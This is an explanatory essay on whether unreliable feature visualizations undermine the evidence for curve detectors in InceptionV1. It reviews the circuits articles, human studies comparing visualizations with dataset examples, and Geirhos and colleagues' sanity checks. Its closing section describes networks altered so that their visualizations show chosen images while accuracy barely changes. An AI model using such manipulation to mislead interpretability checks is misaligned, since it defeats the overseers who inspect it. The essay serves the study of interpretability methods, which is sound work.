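# Do Unreliable Feature Visualizations Undermine the Circuits Evidence in Vision Models?

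## Curve detectors, feature visualization and the dispute

Feature visualization uses an optimization program to build an image that drives the output of one small component of a neural network as high as possible. Researchers infer from the image what the component detects. In 2020 and 2021, a group at OpenAI used such images, along with several other methods, to argue that many components of an image classifier detect things a person can name, such as a curve or a dog's head. The group argued this most thoroughly for ten components it called curve detectors. Later experiments gave reasons to distrust the images, and it is still unclear how much of the earlier work depends on them.

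### Units, weights and activations

An image enters a neural network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The network passes these numbers through a series of layers, and each layer computes new numbers from the ones before it. In a convolutional network, a common design for work with images, most layers do this with filters. A filter is a small block of numbers, the weights. The network places the filter over one patch of its input, multiplies every input number by the weight that sits on it, and adds up the products together with a constant, the bias. If the total is negative, the network replaces it with zero, a step known as ReLU. The filter then moves on to the next patch, with the same weights, until it has covered the whole input. In symbols, the result at position (x, y) is

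a(x, y) = max(0, b + Σ w(i, j, c) · h(x + i, y + j, c))

where h is the previous layer's output, w the weights and b the bias, and the sum runs over every place (i, j) in the filter and every channel c of the previous layer.

The results of one filter together form a channel. A unit is one channel of a convolutional layer, or one neuron of a fully connected layer, in which each neuron takes input from the entire previous layer. (The OpenAI group mostly uses "neuron" for both in its articles.) A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input, and the unit fires when its activation rises above zero. Each weight applies to a particular channel of the previous layer, so weights also connect units to one another. Activity in the earlier unit, at the weight's position in the filter, raises the later unit's activation if the weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative.

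The network is InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) presented it in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* as their winning entry in that year's ImageNet classification challenge, which had about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. It has 22 layers with weights and takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. Most of it consists of modules that run filters of several sizes side by side and stack the results. One of the early modules, which the OpenAI group calls mixed3b, outputs a block of 28 × 28 × 480 numbers, which is 480 units with an activation at each of 784 positions in the image. The ten curve detectors are among these units.

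Nobody chose what those 480 units should respond to. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts all the weights so that the network gets better at sorting photographs into categories such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. "Curve" is not one of the categories, so if a unit partway through the network does detect curves, it came to do so as a by-product of learning to classify objects.

### Building a feature visualization

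Feature visualization changes the input image while keeping the network's weights fixed, the reverse of training. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) described a procedure that later work treats as standard. The program starts with an image of random noise, feeds it through the network and records the activation of a chosen unit. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for every pixel, how much the activation would change if that pixel changed slightly. It alters the whole image a little in the direction that raises the activation, then repeats the process with the new image. The paper used 2,560 such steps.

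Without further restrictions, this recipe produces mostly fine-grained noise that excites the unit strongly but looks like nothing recognizable. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert compared these patterns to optical illusions and thought they were closely related to adversarial examples, inputs that fool a network through changes a person would hardly notice. To get a readable picture, the program must restrict the images it can produce, which is called regularization. One approach penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image at each step, which removes noise but also weakens real edges. Another randomly shifts, rescales and rotates the image before every step, so that only patterns that survive small changes can accumulate. The 2017 recipe shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5% and rotates it by up to 5 degrees. It also works on a transformed version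 of the image, in which colours and spatial frequencies vary independently, which further reduces noise. A third approach adds a second model that has learned what photographs look like. It gives the most realistic pictures but the least certain evidence about the unit, because a viewer cannot easily tell which parts come from the unit and which from the second model.

So a visualization always depends on both the network and the restrictions that a researcher chose, but people who use these images as evidence tend to treat everything in them as information about the unit.

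A dataset example is a natural image from the dataset, shown with the activation it causes in the unit. Unlike a feature visualization, it requires no optimization. Researchers can compare images that excite the unit strongly, moderately and hardly at all, whereas a visualization shows only the extreme. But if a unit fires for photographs of dogs, the cause might be the fur, the eyes or the lawn behind the dog. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argued that optimization can separate the causes of a unit's activation from things that merely correlate with them.

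One case in their own article shows why it helps to have both. The plain visualization of one unit in layer mixed4a contains eyes and downward-curving edges, so a viewer might wrongly conclude that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. The program can also produce several images at once, with an extra term in the objective that favours differences between them. Some of these images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upward, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. Dataset examples broadly supported this, and they included a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit. The article concludes, "By itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding."

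### The circuits program and its test case

Three years later, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) published *Zoom In*, the first in a series of articles in the online journal Distill on what they called circuits. They took early cell biology as their model for research. Most interpretability research, they wrote, tries to give a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour. They proposed studying individual units and weights instead, for thousands of hours if necessary. They made three claims, which they labelled speculative. The first was that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the units in a layer (often just one unit). The second was that features connect through weights to form circuits. The third was that similar features and circuits appear in different networks trained on different tasks, though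 they had only anecdotal evidence for this. They wrote that both features and circuits can be "rigorously studied and understood".

Olah and colleagues called a feature meaningful if it responds to a property of the input that a person can articulate, such as a curve or a floppy ear. They acknowledged that some units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1, for example, fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. But they held that the typical unit, or failing that some other direction in the layer, makes sense when studied closely. They also wanted claims about circuits to be falsifiable, in that a person who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

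Many other researchers doubted the premise. Olah and colleagues listed research suggesting that networks rely mainly on texture, local structure or patterns invisible to people, that meaningful units matter less than uninterpretable ones, and that researchers had misread units that looked meaningful. They thought part of the trouble was that people lacked clear terms to distinguish an object detector from a detector of some texture that usually goes with the object.

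Olah and colleagues began their argument with curve detectors, which are a modest step up from edge detectors. Almost everyone accepts that the first layers of a vision network contain edge detectors, but many doubt that later layers contain detectors for ears, cars or faces. Curve detectors are also practical to study, because researchers can generate thousands of artificial curves with exact control over angle and radius, and mixed3b is close enough to the input that they can trace the connections all the way back to the pixels. The ten units respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at its own orientation, and respond more strongly when the two sides of the curve differ in colour. Olah and colleagues distinguished them from units that use curves to detect something else, such as circles or spirals.

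Curves are an easy test case for the same reasons they are a good one. A sceptic who accepted curve detectors would be making a real concession, but could still consistently doubt the dog-head detector.

### Seven arguments

*Zoom In* lists seven arguments that these units detect curves. Olah and colleagues called them a general toolkit, none of it specific to curves.

1. Feature visualization: when a program optimizes an image to excite one of the units, the result reliably contains curves.
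2. Dataset examples: the ImageNet photographs that excite a unit most contain curves at the expected orientation, and those that excite it moderately contain poorer or tilted ones.
3. Synthetic examples: drawn curves excite a unit only near its own orientation, and straight lines and sharp corners do not excite it strongly.
4. Joint tuning: as an experimenter rotates a photograph that excites one unit, that unit's activation fades and the next unit's rises.
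5. Feature implementation: the weights leading into the units amount to a readable method for detecting curves.
6. Feature use: the later units that draw on them respond to things with curves in them, such as circles, spirals and rounded solids.
7. Handwritten circuits: a researcher who sets all the weights by hand, following the supposed method, gets units that behave much like the originals.

Only the first item is a feature visualization. Synthetic examples and tuning experiments come from visual neuroscience, where researchers have long recorded from cells while showing an animal controlled stimuli. The three arguments about weights have no close equivalent there, because nobody can read off all of a living cell's connections. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) tests the handwritten version by comparing hand-set and trained units on drawn curves, and finds that the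 hand-set units approximate the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations.

Olah and colleagues drew fairly careful conclusions from this evidence and did not rule out that the units had a rare second function. They said that curves cause the units to fire, that each unit responds to a different orientation, and that any other stimulus that activates the units must be rare or have only a weak effect.

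### Four claims about one set of units

The group's follow-up article on the ten units distinguished four of the things "this unit detects curves" can mean: causality, generality, purity and family.

Causality is the claim that the units respond to curves themselves and not to something that usually comes with curves. For this the article cites feature visualization and a related method, attribution. Attribution takes one photograph and multiplies each earlier unit's activation by the weight that connects it to the curve detector, which gives that unit's contribution to the response. The calculation is exact except that it leaves out one intermediate ReLU. Because a list of several hundred products is hard for a person to interpret, the group used feature visualization to turn it back into a picture. Both pieces of evidence cited for causality therefore depend on feature visualization, and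 a fault in it could affect both.

Olah and colleagues argued that a visualization establishes a causal link because the optimizer put everything in the image there to raise the unit's activation. This is partly true. The image does make the unit fire, and it contains a curve. But the restrictions on the optimizer also shape the image, and a picture of the unit's extreme response does not show which part of an ordinary photograph makes it fire.

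Generality is the claim that the units respond to a wide variety of curves, over a broad range of radii and largely regardless of colour, brightness and texture. The evidence comes from drawn stimuli, in which the experimenters varied these properties directly.

Purity is the claim that the units have no meaningful secondary function. To test this, the group sorted photographs by how strongly they excited a unit, classified what was in them and looked at the attribution images. It also noted that visualizations still showed curves when a term rewarding variety was included, which counts against the kind of mixture seen in the cat-and-car unit.

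The family claim is that the ten units together cover every orientation. The joint tuning experiment is the most direct test of this. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied a sparse autoencoder, a model that learns to represent a layer's activations as a few active directions out of many, and found curve features that the well-studied family lacks. This counts somewhat against treating the ten as a complete set, but it gives no reason to think that any of them detects something other than curves.

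### The dispute

The case against feature visualization has grown since then. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) altered networks so that the visualizations showed images of their choosing while behaviour on photographs hardly changed. They also found warning signs in unaltered networks, proved limits on what visualizations can reveal, and cited experiments in which people struggled to interpret them. They recommend using visualizations to explore rather than to confirm, and always alongside other methods. A defender of the curve detectors can answer that the circuits group used six other methods and that the 2017 article had already said visualizations were not enough, so both sides agree that they need support from other evidence.

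The strength of the answer depends on the claim. It is nearly decisive for generality, because drawing an arc on a plain background involves no optimizer, and for family, because rotating photographs doesn't either. It holds only partly for purity, which a person's sorting of photographs supports independently but the attribution pictures do not. Causality seems the most vulnerable claim, because the article supports it only with visualization and attribution, though the group already had better evidence in the drawn arcs. A bare arc leaves out the clock faces and wheels that accompany curves in photographs, so if the unit still fires, the curve is a very good candidate for the cause.

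Arguments 5 and 6, which rely on weights, are less independent of feature visualizations than the numbered list suggests. To say that a curve detector draws on earlier line detectors, someone must first have labelled those earlier units as line detectors, and the group used visualizations, among other things, for such labels.

The defence is weakest for units that nobody has studied with drawn stimuli or hand-set weights. Writing about the dog-head detector, Olah and colleagues called a visualization and dataset examples alone "already quite a strong argument". For a unit with only these two kinds of evidence, anyone who accepts the later criticism is left with just the dataset examples.

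## Experiments on what people learn from visualizations

If researchers labelled a unit from pictures alone, the label can be no better than what people can learn from those pictures. In three studies between 2020 and 2023, researchers in Tübingen, Germany, measured how much people learn from such pictures. They used psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how people judge controlled stimuli. Participants looked at pictures that strongly excite a unit and then had to predict which of two photographs would excite it more.

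### One trial, step by step

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task. For a unit such as 189 in mixed3a, an early InceptionV1 layer that they tested, the participant sees nine reference images that strongly excite the unit on one side of the screen and nine that push its activation far below zero on the other. The researchers measure activation before ReLU removes negative values and average it over all positions in the image. In the middle are two new photographs, one from each extreme. The participant picks the one that seems to go with the exciting references and rates their confidence from 1 to 3. The screen then shows the right answer.

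For this unit, the difference seems to be between horizontal and vertical stripes. The stripes are easy to see in the reference photographs, so the participant only has to look for the same stripes in the two new photographs. When the references are feature visualizations, the lines seem to run in random directions, and it is much less clear what to look for.

Accuracy is the share of trials in which people choose correctly. Random guessing gives 50% on average, which is the chance level. On unit 189, eight of ten participants chose correctly with photographs as references, and seven of ten with feature visualizations. Ten people guessing at random would give at least eight correct answers about 5% of the time, and at least seven about 17% of the time. Neither result means much by itself, so the researchers averaged over many units.

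Accuracy also makes people look better informed than they are, because half of all guesses are right. Suppose people either know the answer or flip a coin. If a is the accuracy, the share of trials in which they know the answer is

k = 2a − 1

If people either knew the answer or guessed between two options, 82% accuracy would mean that they knew it in 64% of trials, and 60% accuracy would mean that they knew it in only 20%. People can also have partial knowledge, so these figures are only approximate.

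### Photographs against synthetic images

In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 units in a darkened lab. Thirty-six were chosen at random, one from each of the four branches (sets of filters that run side by side) in each of InceptionV1's nine modules. The researchers hand-picked the other nine because their visualizations looked easy to interpret. Each participant judged every unit once with feature visualizations made by the 2017 recipe, once with dataset examples, and once with no references, using different photographs each time.

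Without reference images, people were close to chance. Feature visualizations raised their accuracy to 82%, so the images carry information about the units. But dataset examples, included as a simple baseline, raised it to 92%. People were also more confident with dataset examples, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly.

The researchers ran a second lab experiment with 13 laypeople and 10 experts on 80 units. Later, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, repeated the task online with many more people. These are the accuracies when participants saw nine images of each kind:

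| Experiment | Participants | Feature visualizations | Dataset examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lab experiment | 10 | 82% | 92% |
| Second lab experiment | 23 | 72% | 91% |
| Online repeat | 260 (130 per condition) | 65% | 84% |

The three rows cover different units, so they aren't strictly comparable, but participants did better with dataset examples in all three. The result for feature visualizations looks less stable than the 82% in the paper's abstract suggests. By the formula above, the online participants knew the answer in about 30% of trials with feature visualizations.

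The second lab experiment also varied how many images people saw. With a single exciting image per unit, as in many publications, people were 64% accurate with a visualization and 73% accurate with a dataset example. Experts did no better than laypeople. Accuracy was only slightly higher for the hand-picked units than for the random ones in the first experiment, and tests on each kind of reference separately found no significant difference. So the poor results don't seem to come from an unlucky draw of units.

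One could object that the comparison is unfair because participants had to judge photographs, which look more like other photographs than like synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues anticipated this and answered that people want to explain how units behave on natural images, so natural images are the right test. That is reasonable if the goal is prediction, but it doesn't show that people with dataset examples understood the unit better. Suppose a unit detects feathers. Its dataset examples will mostly show birds, and so will new photographs that excite it. A participant who thinks "birds" will choose correctly without having separated the feathers from the beaks or the sky.

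The reason the synthetic images did worse is less certain. They excite the units about ten times as strongly as the photographs do, so they show behaviour that photographs rarely produce. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the optimization at the level of activation that photographs reach, the images hardly resembled anything meaningful. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the synthetic images may do worse because the network processes them differently from natural images through most of its layers.

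### Covering part of the photograph

Synthetic images were supposed to solve problems like the feather example. If they do, and people can read them, then people who see feature visualizations should be good at predicting what happens when someone changes a photograph. The 2021 study tested this prediction.

The study's instructions gave an example with a photograph of a bird, a dog and some water, and a unit whose visualizations look like birds. The researchers covered the bird with a plain square in one copy of the photograph and the dog in another. The participant had to choose the copy that activates the unit more, which is the one with the dog covered. In the real trials, a program tried every position for a square of 90 by 90 pixels, about a sixth of the image, and filled it with the average colour of the pixels it covered. It kept the position that lowered the activation most and the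 one that left it highest.

The researchers tested 18 random units, two from each module, with ten photographs per unit. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed 50 people in each of five conditions:

- With feature visualizations, accuracy was 67% (the abstract gives 68%).
- With dataset examples, with a mixture of five dataset examples and four feature visualizations, or with dataset examples blurred everywhere except in the most important patch, it was between 66% and 67%.
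- With no references at all, it was 60%.

Only the last condition differed significantly from the others. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of interpretability research, defines the utility of an explanation as accuracy with it minus accuracy without it. By this measure, feature visualizations had a utility of seven percentage points, and the other explanations tested had about the same.

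Even seven points may overstate how much the visualizations help. The researchers calculated how well a person could do by following a simple rule without looking at any references. Choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible gives 63% accuracy, as does choosing the copy in which the square covers the plainer region. The best conditions beat these rules by about four points. Carelessness among the online participants doesn't seem to explain the small margin, since the two first authors, who designed the task, completed every condition themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher.

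This is direct evidence against the idea that feature visualizations give people a special insight into causes. It is weaker evidence that they contain no causal information, because the blurred photographs didn't help either. Those images come close to showing people which part of the photograph matters, yet people still got a third of the trials wrong, so some of the difficulty must come from the task. A square of fixed size often covers only part of the relevant region, or covers other things as well, and Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its precision. People also did better when the two squares had very different effects on the unit. With more precise edits to the photographs, performance might differ between the conditions.

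The researchers also ruled out the possibility that the squares make the photographs so strange that the network behaves abnormally. The network's top five categories for the covered and uncovered versions overlapped in 97.8% of cases.

In a summary of these experiments, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems states that feature visualization gives people no more information than simple baselines. That is true if the baseline is a set of dataset examples, but in both studies, people with feature visualizations did better than people with no references.

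### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

Both studies used InceptionV1, and another network might have given better results. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the original two-photograph task on nine networks, from InceptionV1 with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. They randomly chose 84 units from each network and collected 30 answers per unit for each kind of reference image. More than 1,900 people took part, though the researchers discarded many responses that failed their quality checks.

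No network did better than InceptionV1. With dataset examples, average accuracy was around 80% for all nine networks, and most of the differences between them were not statistically significant. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of patches), did worse than InceptionV1. Feature visualizations were less helpful than dataset examples in every network on which the researchers tried both. They did not try feature visualizations on the vision transformers because they found no sound way to make them.

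The study's project page makes a stronger claim, that InceptionV1 is "still more interpretable than eight state-of-the-art vision models", but the significance tests don't show a clear win over all eight. In the feature visualization condition, for instance, a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples beat every other network except InceptionV1, and the two are probably best regarded as tied. InceptionV1 may also have had an advantage because researchers developed the visualization method on it. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tried to correct for this by adjusting the number of optimization steps and the strength of the variety term for each unit.

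The circuits work studied a network that is about as readable as any in the comparison, so its successes may not carry over to newer networks. But the mediocre results for feature visualizations also come from this network, so a bad choice of model can't explain them.

Another result from the same study is probably the most worrying one for anyone who labels units from extreme images. In all the trials so far, the two photographs came from the very ends of the unit's range. The researchers repeated the task with less extreme photographs but the same references, using two networks, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on 400 million images from the web. In the mildest version, the exciting photograph came from the 99th percentile, so it still excited the unit more than 99% of photographs do. Accuracy with dataset examples dropped sharply, and accuracy with feature visualizations fell almost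 to chance.

They considered whether the harder trials were unfair, since a unit might respond to one thing at the extreme and another at moderate levels, in which case the references would give no clue to the harder photographs. They looked at the activations of 15 random InceptionV1 units and found that each formed one smooth hump, with no separate peak at the top. That makes a sudden change of behaviour less likely but doesn't exclude it, since two kinds of image can easily overlap in one smooth distribution. They also didn't run the harder trials on InceptionV1, so how far its scores would fall is unknown.

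In *Curve Detectors*, the circuits group (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) had already warned that a unit might behave quite differently when it fires weakly, and wrote that there was "no substitute" for looking at how it responds to images from the dataset.

### Automated scores and newer visualizations

Tests with people are expensive. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly seven thousand units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. Several groups have therefore tried to replace human viewers. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes an automated version of the two-photograph task. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* presents a score that closely reproduces the ranking of networks from the human answers. The paper applies the score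 to more than 70 million units in 835 vision models and finds that networks that classify better tend to have less interpretable units, which agrees with the human results.

*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced MACO, a method meant to improve the pictures, and tested it with a version of the covered-patch task. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that, among the 174 people analyzed, the type of visualization significantly predicted whether they chose correctly. This is a better result for visualizations than the 2021 study found. However, all the units came from the output layer, where each unit stands for a category such as a dog breed, and people can often guess what matters for a category without help. In a pilot that placed the patches differently, participants who saw no visualization got 83% of trials right.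 People can't guess what a unit in the middle of the network is for in this way.

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly measures how clear the meaning of a set of examples is, rather than whether people can use the examples to predict a unit's activations. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes automatic measures of how clear a common theme is in a set of examples and how many different themes the set contains, with user studies to check them against human perception. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a blinded pilot on 100 features from a sparse autoencoder. Four people and two AI models looked at sets of four synthetic images, described the shared meaning and rated its clarity from 1 to 4. Images from a new method, EnergyDPS, were rated clearer than those from MACO. But a clear image can still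 give a wrong idea of the unit, and the raters didn't have to predict any activations.

None of these studies repeats the prediction task with better visualizations on the middle layers of InceptionV1, so the 2020 to 2023 results for the units that the circuits group studied still stand.

### Were curve detectors among the units?

The first two studies almost certainly didn't test any of the ten curve detectors in layer mixed3b. Borowski and colleagues list every unit they tested. Their first experiment used mixed3b units 64, 178, 390, 430 and 462, which don't include 3b:379, the most closely studied curve detector. Only unit 390 is in the branch with 5 × 5 filters, where the curve detectors are, so at most one of the five could be a curve detector. Their second experiment used no units from mixed3b. The 2021 study used two mixed3b units, 178 and 430, and neither is in the 5 × 5 branch.

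Whether the 2023 study tested any curve detectors depends on which units were randomly drawn. If the draw was even across the nine modules, about nine of the 84 units sampled from InceptionV1 came from mixed3b, where 10 of the 480 units are curve detectors, so the chance that the sample contains even one is roughly one in five. Anyone can check, because the researchers released the answers for each unit as a dataset, *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). A single curve detector with 30 answers wouldn't settle much, though, since the researchers accepted an uncertainty of about ten percentage points on each unit's score.

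Results by layer don't help much either. In the first experiment, mixed3a and the last module, mixed5b, seemed slightly harder than the rest, and there was no other clear trend. In the 2023 study, a layer's depth was a poor predictor of its score in most networks. In the 2021 study, unit 430 of mixed3b was the only one of the 18 units on which people did clearly worse than chance. But this unit is in a different branch, and its references gave no clear idea of what it responds to, so it is hard to see what anyone could learn from it about curves.

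An average over random units is a poor guide to ten particular ones because scores vary greatly between units. For some units in the first experiment, all ten participants were right with both kinds of reference. For one unit in mixed4d, nine were right with dataset examples but only four with feature visualizations, and for one in mixed5b it was the other way round. The average would be a sensible first guess at how well people could predict 3b:379 from pictures if we knew only that it belonged to InceptionV1, but we know much more about it.

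Curve detectors might do better than average, because the circuits group picked them as a clean case and because easy units in the first experiment tended to have clear shapes or object parts. This is only a guess, though, and the hand-picked units in that experiment did little better than the others. Collecting 30 answers on each of the ten curve detectors would test it directly, and would cost less than $50 for one kind of reference image at the price that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated.

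### Accuracy and labels

Even that test wouldn't show whether "curve" is the right label, because people can match photographs with the wrong idea of what the unit detects, or with no idea at all. A participant who looks at the references for a curve detector and thinks "wheels" would correctly choose a bicycle over a brick wall, and so would someone who thought "curve with its opening to the left". Borowski and colleagues wrote that they were "often surprised that participants identified the correct image", which suggests that many correct answers came without a reason anyone could put into words.

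A low score doesn't show that a label is wrong, either. A person may correctly decide that a unit detects curves but miss the orientation, and then choose the wrong photograph when both contain curves. The studies also average a unit's activation over the whole image, which favours photographs full of curves, while the claim about curve detectors is about what makes the unit fire at one place in the image.

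Testing a unit's label requires stimuli that separate it from rival labels, such as a bare arc and a wheel with its curves broken up, or an arc and the same arc rotated. The psychophysics studies used photographs from the ends of each unit's activation range. That was the right choice for comparing methods fairly, but the trials were not designed to distinguish "curve" from "wheel".

The circuits group can fairly reply that participants in all three studies saw only pictures, and that in the covered-patch study they typically answered within four to nine seconds. They had no weights and no tuning curves (plots of how a unit's activation changes as an experimenter rotates a stimulus). The case for curve detectors used both, and the group also sorted photographs for 3b:379 by hand. Participants' poor performance with pictures alone doesn't refute a case that also rests on this other evidence.

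This reply defends the conclusion about curves but not the first of the seven arguments, Olah and colleagues' claim that a feature visualization by itself establishes a causal link. The 2021 study tested something close to that claim and found no advantage for feature visualizations over dataset examples. The image may still contain the cause, and people may be bad at reading it, but circuits researchers rely on the same kind of reading when they label a unit from its visualization.

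The reply also doesn't apply to units whose labels rest only on pictures. For those units, the participants had roughly the same evidence as the researcher who wrote the label, though much less time to think about it. Expertise doesn't seem to help, since experts in the lab did no better than laypeople. More time might, but none of the three studies varied how long people could look.

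## Tests of the visualization method on networks and in theory

The participants in these experiments may have done poorly because the images are weak evidence or because people read them badly. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos and colleagues tested the images without human participants. Their measurements on an ordinary network matter more here than their altered networks or their theorems, because the circuits group studied an unaltered InceptionV1.

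### Following an image through InceptionV1

If a unit responds to cats and its feature visualization shows what makes the network respond to cats, the network should process the visualization much as it processes a photograph of a cat. Cat photographs share paws, whiskers and fur, so they should activate similar units in each layer leading up to that unit, and a good visualization should activate those units too. Geirhos and colleagues test this expectation with what they call a sanity check.

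The test used units in the last layer of InceptionV1, which has one unit for each ImageNet category. Training pushes each of these units to respond to its own category, so nobody disputes what they are for, whereas the right labels for units in the middle of the network are disputed.

For each pair of images, they took all the activations in a layer and computed the Spearman correlation. This measure ranks the activations for each image and compares the rankings. It is 1 if the order is identical, around 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With n activations and a difference d between the two ranks of each, and no ties, it is

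ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

In a layer with only four activations, a photograph might give 9, 5, 2 and 0, and a visualization 30, 4, 12 and 1. The ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 for the photograph and 1, 3, 2, 4 for the visualization, so Σ d² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The visualization's larger values don't lower ρ, which is fair because feature visualizations excite units far more strongly than photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues got the same result with two other common measures, Pearson correlation and cosine similarity.

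A correlation of 0.8 means little without something to compare it with, so they computed three averages for each layer:

- S_same, between two photographs of the same category
- S_diff, between two photographs of different categories
- S_vis, between a photograph and a feature visualization of the same category

They then rescaled the third so that the other two became 1 and 0:

r = (S_vis − S_diff) / (S_same − S_diff)

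An r of 1 means that a cat visualization resembles a cat photograph as closely as another cat photograph does, and an r of 0 means that it resembles one no more than a photograph of a pizza does. In an invented example, a layer with S_same = 0.30, S_diff = 0.20 and S_vis = 0.21 has r = 0.01/0.10 = 0.1, and a layer with 0.70, 0.10 and 0.55 has r = 0.45/0.60 = 0.75.

They counted 138 layers and sub-layers in InceptionV1 and estimated that a full comparison would take about 1,800 years. They therefore picked ten of the 1,000 categories at random, made ten visualizations for each, left out photographs that the network misclassified, and compared only a fraction of the remaining pairs.

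In the first two thirds of the network, r was roughly zero, meaning that cat photographs were about as similar to cat visualizations as they were to photographs of flowers or aeroplanes. Similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that "feature visualization does not explain how neural networks process natural images".

The rise at the end is not very reassuring. The optimizer targets a unit in the last layer, so an image has to produce something cat-like near that layer to succeed. As Geirhos and colleagues point out, similar late activations also don't prove that the network reached them by the same route for both images.

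But the low scores earlier on may partly reflect how the comparison was made. The correlation compares activations separately for each unit at each position, which gives 802,816 values in the largest layer, so it depends on where in the image a unit fires as well as on whether it fires. Photographs usually have one main object and some background. Feature visualizations often repeat a pattern across the frame, which Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) count among the method's main faults in *VITAL*. If a unit for cat ears fired strongly for both images but in different places, the correlation would miss much of the agreement. Averaging each unit over all positions first, as the experiments with people did, would show how much of the gap comes from layout.

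The ratio is also unreliable where S_same and S_diff are close, because it then divides one small number by another. Geirhos and colleagues dropped the few layers where the gap was below 0.01 and smoothed the results over seven neighbouring layers. They accept that a visualization might reasonably differ from photographs in low-level features such as colours and edges. Their objection mainly concerns the middle layers, where the 2017 article on feature visualization had described units for object parts and complex concepts.

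### Unfamiliar images

An anonymous reviewer asked whether the visualizations fail the check only because they are out of distribution, meaning unlike the photographs the network was trained on. Geirhos and colleagues tried to answer this with two more sets of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has new photographs of the same categories as ImageNet, and standard models lose roughly 10 to 15% in accuracy on them. NINCO contains only objects from outside the ImageNet categories, so it differs from ImageNet much more.

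Geirhos and colleagues recomputed S_same and S_diff with photographs from each new set and compared the old S_vis with these new baselines. The activations for two NINCO photographs of the same kind of object were not much less similar than those for two ImageNet photographs of the same category. A large drop in similarity would be expected if unfamiliarity by itself scrambled the activations. Except in the last few layers, the NINCO pairs were also far more similar than an ImageNet photograph and a visualization of its own category. The researchers concluded that unfamiliarity either plays no part or is much greater for the visualizations than for NINCO.

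It seems quite likely that the visualizations are much further from ImageNet than NINCO is. The control also compares unfamiliar photographs with each other, while S_vis in the original test compares a photograph with a very different kind of image. A closer control would compare, for example, cat photographs with pencil drawings of cats. If the drawings scored as badly as the visualizations, the check would be measuring a general difference between photographs and other kinds of image.

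For someone who wants to label units, the cause of the failure matters less than it might seem. An image that fails because it is unlike any photograph still puts the network into a state that photographs don't produce, so its content may be a poor guide to how the network processes photographs.

### What the check implies for mixed3b

Geirhos and colleagues checked only visualizations of last-layer units, but their results are easy to misread because they cover all the earlier layers, including mixed3b. The low similarity in mixed3b reflects how units there respond to a visualization of "cat", not to a visualization of a curve detector such as 3b:379. Citing the result against the curve detectors extends it to a kind of unit that the check didn't cover.

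The check could be adapted to curve detectors, which have no ImageNet category. A researcher could replace the "same category" images with patches of photographs that excite 3b:379, and the "different category" images with patches that excite a detector for another orientation, then compare them across the layers before mixed3b. This would partly beg the question, because the dataset examples would stand in for the right answer, but it would show whether visualizations and photographs excite the unit by the same route.

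There are reasons to expect a better result than for class units. Mixed3b is the second of nine modules, so the two routes have few layers in which to diverge. A class visualization can also collect fragments, such as scattered eyes and ears, that no photograph combines in that way, while a curve is much simpler to draw. But the check found the least similarity in the early layers, and a visualization of a mixed3b unit also activates it far more strongly than photographs do. Without the experiment, it is hard to say which considerations matter more.

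Geirhos and colleagues describe the check as necessary but not sufficient, because a visualization could pass and still mislead. They give the example of a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. If a unit responds to grass but its visualization shows a realistic cow on grass, the network would process the image much like a photograph. The image would pass, and the viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. Dataset examples pass automatically because they are photographs, but they don't always reveal what a unit responds to.

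### Networks altered to mislead

Geirhos and colleagues also altered networks to change their visualizations. In one version of InceptionV1, every last-layer unit had the visualization of some other unit. They could also make the visualizations show pictures they chose, such as the Mona Lisa. The network still classified photographs almost as well as before, with its top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which its first choice of category is right, falling from 69.146% to 68.744%. In a ResNet-50, a later and deeper network, they gave all 512 units of one layer nearly the same visualization with no loss of accuracy. The altered networks also chose the same category as the originals for at least 98.6% of the photographs in ImageNet-V2 and NINCO.

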